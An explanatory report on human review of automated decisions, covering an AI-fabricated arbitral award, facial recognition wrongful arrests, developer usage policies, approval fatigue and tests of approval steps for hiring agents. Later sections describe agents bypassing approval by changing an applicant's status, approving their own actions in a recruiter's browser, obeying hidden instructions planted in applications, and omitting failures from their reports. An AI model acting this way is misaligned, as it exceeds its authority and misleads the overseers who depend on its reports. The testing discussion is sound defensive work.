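A Quebec court had stronger evidence in a different case. In April 2026 it annulled an arbitral award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The law firm calls it the first publicly reported annulment of this kind. The court held that AI may assist an arbitrator's decision but must not drive it. Anyone could check the citations without access to the arbitrator's computer, which wasn't true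 of most of LaPaglia's evidence. This arbitrator too might have decided first and generated the citations afterwards, but the award would still not have given the parties the arbitrator's real reasons.

### When a lead becomes an arrest

Many American police departments have a rule that a facial recognition match is only a lead. The software compares a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and suggests people who look similar. An officer must find independent evidence before arresting anyone. The rule clearly separates the software's recommendation from the officer's decision.

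In an investigation published in January 2025, the Washington Post reviewed documents from 23 police departments that had detailed records of their use of facial recognition software. Fifteen of these departments, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, according to an extract on Slashdot. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. Police wrote in one report that an uncorroborated result was a "100% match", and in another that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Police had often failed to check alibis and had sometimes ignored contrary evidence, even DNA, according to Fortune (2025).

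The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States, two of them previously unreported. One of those arrested, a man named Gatlin, had no apparent connection to the crime scene. He went to jail because he couldn't pay a $75,000 cash bond, and it took him more than two years to clear his name.

Facial recognition software suggests a suspect because he looks like the person on camera. That resemblance also makes him the man an honest witness is most likely to pick by mistake from a set of photographs, so the witness's choice isn't independent evidence, although an officer may think it is. A phone record or a receipt that places him elsewhere is independent because it doesn't depend on his face.

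Robert Williams was an early victim of such a mistake in Detroit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the city's police on his behalf in 2021, and Detroit later paid him $300,000 without admitting liability, according to the AI Incident Database. The settlement is not a court finding about what the officers did.

ACLU of Georgia now describes more than a dozen wrongful arrests that followed from police reliance on facial recognition, including several in 2025. In one of them, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant obtained by police in Fargo, North Dakota. Officers who carry out such an arrest may know nothing about the match behind it, so their involvement doesn't necessarily add another review.

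### Which facts mattered, and how they came out

Most of these organisations either had a rule or procedure that left the decision to a person, or said that people had made it. The useful evidence was about what those people did in particular cases.

| Case | Most useful evidence about the decision | How outsiders learned of it | What a court has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | An interview with one driver, and no proof of contact with three others | Lawsuit | Three deactivations were solely automated; human intervention was plausible in the fourth |
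| Workday | How each employer used the recommendations, which nobody has yet established | Lawsuit | Nothing yet on the employers' reviews |
| Meta | The selection criteria and who applied them, both in dispute | Lawsuit | Nothing yet on who chose |
| Cigna | Denials without opening files, and the average time | Internal documents and former staff | Nothing in the investigation is a court finding |
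| LaPaglia | The arbitrator's remarks and errors in the award | The losing party | Nothing, because the court lacked jurisdiction |
| Quebec arbitration | Citations that don't exist | The award itself | The arbitrator delegated the decision |
| Facial recognition | Police reports and unchecked alibis | Public records and interviews | Detroit settled without admitting liability |

Timing was decisive in the reporting on Cigna because the time spent on each case was so short. Four minutes a case would have proved very little. Staffing mattered at Uber mainly because the company couldn't say what its employees knew. Requiring two employees to agree doesn't help if neither records why they agreed. Uber's vague messages to three drivers were weaker evidence, since an investigator can review a case carefully and still explain the decision badly.

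Who has the burden of proof also matters. Uber lost three of the four claims because it couldn't show a real review, and the drivers didn't have to show what happened in Krakow. LaPaglia had to make his case without access to the arbitrator's drafts. A company that keeps poor records is therefore at risk when it has the burden of proof, but fairly safe when the person challenging the decision has it.

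People affected by a decision usually see only the result. The organisation that made it has the logs, may call them trade secrets, and has little reason to volunteer them. Current employees also risk their jobs if they talk, which may be why former staff were so important in the Cigna investigation.

Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds* reports that Miami's chief public defender didn't know how many of his clients police had identified with facial recognition until the Post gave him a list, even though criminal defendants have lawyers and a right to challenge the evidence. After seeing the newspaper's findings, Miami police and prosecutors said they would revise their policies to require clearer disclosure.

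Cases also come to light more easily when the result is wrong. If police arrest a guilty man on nothing but a match, he may plead guilty without anyone asking about the missing evidence. The officer broke the same rule as in Gatlin's case, but the arrest won't appear on any list of wrongful arrests. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports the Post's warning that the eight known cases "are probably a small sample of the problem", because most departments don't have to disclose when they use the software.

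The number of known cases depends on how often people rubber-stamp decisions and how likely each instance is to become public. Suppose one industry rubber-stamps 20 decisions a year and half become public, while another rubber-stamps a million, of which one in 100,000 becomes public. Each would have ten known cases a year, so the two industries would look equally careless by that count, although the second rubber-stamps 50,000 times as many decisions.

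The Post had earlier obtained records for about a thousand investigations, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. Dividing the eight wrongful arrests by that number gives 0.8%, but the figure is meaningless because the arrests come from across the country, the investigations come only from departments that released records, and nobody knows how many mistakes remain undiscovered in either group.

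The 23 departments in the later investigation are closer to a sample, because the reporters looked at departments' records as well as known mistakes. But the reporters could include only departments with detailed records, which may be more careful than the rest. The figure of 15 out of 23 is a count of departments, not arrests, so a department that arrested one person on a match alone counts the same as one that did it every week.

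## Tests of AI agents, approval steps and developers' usage rules

In most of these cases a person still had to act before the decision took effect. A Cigna doctor clicked, an arbitrator signed, and an officer made the arrest. An AI agent can take that last step itself, so an employer that wants a person to decide has to make the agent stop and wait for that person's decision.

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants replaces its screening software with an agent. For each applicant, the agent opens the application, extracts the work history, gives a score, drafts a rejection or an invitation, sends it and closes the file. The employer can correct anything up to and including the draft without the applicant noticing, so the natural place for an approval step is just before the agent sends the letter.

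That approval step can still miss some rejections. Some recruitment systems email applicants automatically when their status changes to "rejected", so if the step covers only the agent's email tool, the agent can trigger the same email by changing the status. The step therefore has to cover every way the agent could reject an applicant, including ways nobody expects it to use. It should also come before the agent archives the low scorers. Otherwise, the recruiter will be approving emails to people whose applications she can no longer easily find.

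An approval step can't stop an omission, because there is no action to approve. If the agent drafts ten invitations and never processes the other applicants, they lose the job without anyone having approved a rejection. One remedy is for the software to list everyone who has waited more than two weeks without a decision.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google require

Most employers pay a developer for access to its models instead of training their own, and they accept its usage rules. At three of the largest developers, these rules limit high-stakes decisions made without a human.

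OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The November 2025 version had "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording also lists transactions and submissions, so it seems to cover an agent that files someone's visa application, even though a government official will decide the case.

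Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets stricter requirements for the reviewer. Before a customer acts on a recommendation from Claude, the company's model, in a high-risk area, a qualified person "must meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. A qualified reviewer has the training or experience to evaluate that kind of output, and a licence where the law requires one. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was used.

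This version took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, prompted partly by Claude's longer and more independent work, but at least one goes further. The previous version, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, applied these requirements only to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. An employer that used Claude only inside its HR department could have argued that no consumer ever saw the output. The new version applies to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. (The high-risk list did lose one item, automated publishing, as Southern (2026), in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, reports.)

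Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the three and the least detailed. It prohibits automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" if nobody supervises them. A recruiter who is on the loop, meaning she watches rejections go out on a dashboard and can stop them but doesn't approve each one, might count as supervising.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
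|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force since 20 November 2026 | In force since 12 November 2026 | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
| Human role | "Human review", without a definition | Meaningful review by a qualified person who can change the result | "Human supervision", without a definition |
| Areas | Employment, credit, housing, insurance, education, legal, medical, migration and others | Eleven areas, each with a list of decisions, such as ranking job candidates or setting a loan's interest rate | Employment, healthcare, finance, legal, housing, insurance and social welfare, as examples |
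| Who is responsible | The customer | The qualified person, for what is decided; the customer, for its agents' actions | The user |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Some wholly favourable decisions; tailored contracts with some governments | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or a substantial public benefit |

Anthropic's wording is the closest of the three to the legal tests, because it requires competence, authority and a review before the decision takes effect. It doesn't specify how long the review should take or what the reviewer should read, so the loan reviewer with 30 seconds per file could claim to comply, although the word "meaningfully" gives Anthropic grounds to disagree.

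Anthropic doesn't require a review when Claude carries out a decision that a person has already made. For example, Claude can write and send a rejection letter alone if a recruiter has read the application and turned it down, but doing so breaks the rules if she hasn't. The policy also excludes fixed rules that leave the model no judgement about the individual. That should cover a check for a driving licence, but not a pass mark on a score that Claude produced. Internal summaries are also excluded unless they are the final recommendation. An employer whose recruiter reads only Claude's summaries could try to rely on this exclusion.

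Claude may also act alone on a few decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim in full or granting a public benefit. Partial payments and invitations to interview don't qualify. Excluding interviews makes sense because an employer with ten slots can invite one applicant only by leaving out another.

The companies differ most on criminal justice. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to arrest, charge, sentence or release early. A tool built on Claude that advised on detention would therefore break Anthropic's rules even if the judge decided independently. OpenAI allows law-enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved, as long as people exercise judgement over high-stakes decisions and remain accountable for them.

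OpenAI's older guidance, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), tells users not to automate decisions on credit, jobs or housing "without human involvement". It also tells them not to automate stock trades or other investments, but mentions no such condition.

*Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note by the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a business with a customer-facing chatbot built on Claude may be held responsible for what its users do. A supplier of recruitment software could be in the same position if the employers that bought it skipped the review. Anthropic also holds customers responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems, so an employer would still be responsible for an unapproved rejection even if the agent had found a route with no approval step.

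### What a developer can see

All three companies can withdraw access from customers who break the rules. Anthropic has a team that monitors use and may warn a customer, slow its access, suspend it or end it. OpenAI also monitors use and lets customers appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a support page, describes a combination of automated systems and human review, followed by notices, restrictions for repeat violations and a right of appeal. Its examples of misuse include fraud and attempts to get around safeguards, but not automated decisions about people. On 30 November 2026 Google added that it normally warns users and then disables only the AI service concerned, according to NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* (Google was explaining why its security software had suspended a developer's whole account by mistake.)

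Monitoring works best for misuse that shows up in the text, such as a request for a phishing email. A missing human review doesn't show up there. Suppose an employer's software sends a CV to the developer's model and gets back "score 42, reject". A recruiter may then spend ten minutes on the application, or the employer's server may send the rejection a second later. The request and the answer are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell them apart.

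The developer can see slightly more when the model runs as an agent, because the model has to request the email tool before anything is sent. But the approval step is often in the employer's software, between that request and the email, where the developer can't see it. A high volume of requests can be suspicious, such as 5,000 rejection emails in one night from a small firm's agent. Even then, the developer can't tell whether the firm is holding the emails for its recruiters to review in the morning.

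The developer can monitor approvals better when people use its own app, because it can record each one and how many seconds it took, though the record shows only that someone clicked, not whether they reviewed the decision.

Until October 2022, developers had to submit their applications to OpenAI for review and wait for approval before launch, according to the changelog in its usage policies. They had to register their applications until November 2022, after which OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring. The old process at least gave OpenAI a chance to ask who would review the output and how, though it would have been hard to continue for every small business that now uses a model.

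None of the three policies requires customers to submit evidence that their reviews take place. A developer could ask its largest customers for the results of seeded tests, which needn't contain any real applicant's data. But a developer that did this alone would risk losing customers to a competitor that didn't ask, so it has little commercial reason to start.

### Approval fatigue

Approving an agent's actions is harder than checking a single score. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an agent usually wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe and appropriate. To judge this well, she needs to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the next action might cause, but the agent produces text faster than she can read it.

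Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts save time, but agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour or leave failures out of their reports.

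Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that oversight erodes the overseer's skills. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in a 1983 paper. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. A recruiter who has approved an agent's choices for two years may no longer be good at reading applications. Developers also commonly use people's responses to train models, so if tired users approve poor work, the next model may learn that the work was good.

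This is a position paper, and its evidence on agents comes largely from programmers, including their own accounts. Other findings come from people writing essays or using chatbots. Together, these findings make a loss of skill plausible, but they don't show how quickly it happens or how many more errors a tired reviewer misses. Poor attention and lost skill also need different remedies, because rest may help a tired recruiter but won't help one who has forgotten how to assess applications.

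Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at well-chosen points and help them understand again what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep up their skills. Recruiters, for example, could keep up theirs by reading 20 applications a week with the agent switched off.

It matters which steps need approval because every unnecessary request uses up attention. Suppose the hiring agent asks permission to open each file, extract the data, score it, draft the letter and send it. For 1,000 applicants, that makes 5,000 requests. At two seconds each, the recruiter spends nearly three hours clicking, mostly on steps that affect nobody. If the employer drops the first four requests and she spends the same time on the 950 rejections, she has about ten seconds for each. That is still too short to read an application, so better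 placing of the approval step can't make up for having too few recruiters.

### From coding to other work

Programmers' approval rates for an agent's requests have the same weakness as loan reviewers' agreement rates. Interruptions are just as easy to misread, because a programmer who turns on automatic approval and interrupts when a change looks wrong may be paying closer attention than one who clicks "yes" every time.

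Mistakes in code are also often easier to notice and undo, because a faulty program often crashes or fails a test and a programmer can usually restore yesterday's version. She has good reason to watch for mistakes, since she will have to repair the damage. Some agents do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database, but for ordinary changes it can be reasonable to let the agent run and correct its work later.

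Hiring has none of these protections. No test fails when an agent rejects the best applicant, and the recruiter never meets the person she should have hired. Once someone else has taken the job, an apology to the rejected applicant doesn't undo the mistake. If a recruiter turned on automatic approval, as a programmer might, every rejection she didn't read would become a solely automated decision. The finding that repeated requests dull attention probably applies to recruiters too, but an employer can't use a rate measured in coding to predict how many bad rejections a recruiter would approve.

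In finance, people who approve payments can learn from their mistakes more easily than people who approve refusals. A bank may discover within hours that it sent a payment to the wrong account, but it rarely finds out which refusals were mistakes.

In legal work, a lawyer can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, much as a programmer can run a test, but may not find out for years, if ever, whether a settlement offer was wise. For security work, Bono's trial is a better guide than a programmer's approval rate, even though its analysts were judging emails rather than approving an agent's actions. They often accepted false all-clear verdicts.

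### Telling an agent to advise but not decide

The simplest safeguard is to instruct the agent to make recommendations but leave the decision to a recruiter. An employer can test whether the agent follows this instruction before using it with real applicants.

The agent being tested should have working copies of the tools for sending letters and changing an applicant's status, so that it could disobey. It should be given several hundred invented applications and, for each one, leave a recommendation and stop. The tester then adds ordinary office pressures. In some runs the recruiter doesn't answer, in others the deadline is an hour away, and in others a manager emails everyone to say the backlog must be cleared today. A few applications should contain a hidden instruction to invite the applicant at once.

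The tester counts how often the agent sends a letter, changes a status or tells an applicant the result. Half of the cases should include a recruiter's valid approval, and in those the agent should act. Without these cases, an agent that never did anything would get a perfect score. Running the same cases without the instruction would show whether it changes the agent's behavior.

If the agent never acts without permission in 300 runs, its true rate of doing so is probably below 1%, by the same reasoning as for reviewers who never override. For an employer with 20,000 applicants a year, the agent could still send up to 200 unapproved letters annually. The result also applies only to that model and those instructions, so the employer would have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model.

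Even if an agent follows the instruction perfectly, it may in effect be making the decisions, because it can recommend 950 rejections and the recruiter can copy them all.

### Testing the approval step

A block in the software is safer than an instruction, because it doesn't depend on the model's choices. The employer should test that too, with a copy of the system and invented applicants. Five acceptance tests, which a buyer runs before putting a system into use, cover the main ways an approval step can fail:

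1. The agent prepares a rejection and the recruiter does nothing. No letter should go out, and the applicant's status shouldn't change. The tester tries every tool that could cause a rejection, then repeats the test with the approval software switched off, since some systems let actions through when a check fails to respond.
2. The recruiter approves a rejection, but the tester holds it back until the approval has expired. The software should refuse to send it and ask again. An applicant may have corrected a mistake in the meantime, so approval on Monday shouldn't authorise a rejection on Friday.
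3. The recruiter approves a letter, and the tester then changes the recipient, the reason or the decision. The software should block it. One way to do this is to compute a short code, called a hash, from the exact action at the moment of approval, and compute it again before sending. If anything has changed, the two codes almost certainly won't match. The tester should also try to use one approval twice.
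4. The agent tries to approve its own action. This is a real danger if it works in the recruiter's browser, where she is already logged in and the "approve" button is just another thing to click. Approval should require something the agent can't reach, such as a confirmation on her phone.
5. The tester compares the log with the letters that the mail server actually sent. Each letter should match one approval, with the reviewer's name, the time and the approved text. The approval software should write this log, because an agent's own account may leave out its failures.

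The third test may annoy people at first, because a strict system will block a harmless letter if the agent adds today's date after the approval. The employer should set the date before the recruiter sees the draft. If the software instead ignores "small" changes, somebody has to decide which changes are small, and changing a single digit can alter a salary offer.

An approval step that passes all five tests proves that an authorised person allowed each action before it happened. This is useful evidence for the legal requirement that review come before the decision takes effect, and in a dispute like Meta's it would at least have settled who approved each name. But it doesn't prove that the person judged the case. A recruiter could approve 950 rejections one by one in 32 minutes, at two seconds each, and every approval would be valid, current and correctly logged. To find out whether she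 reads the applications, the employer has to put seeded cases in the same queue.
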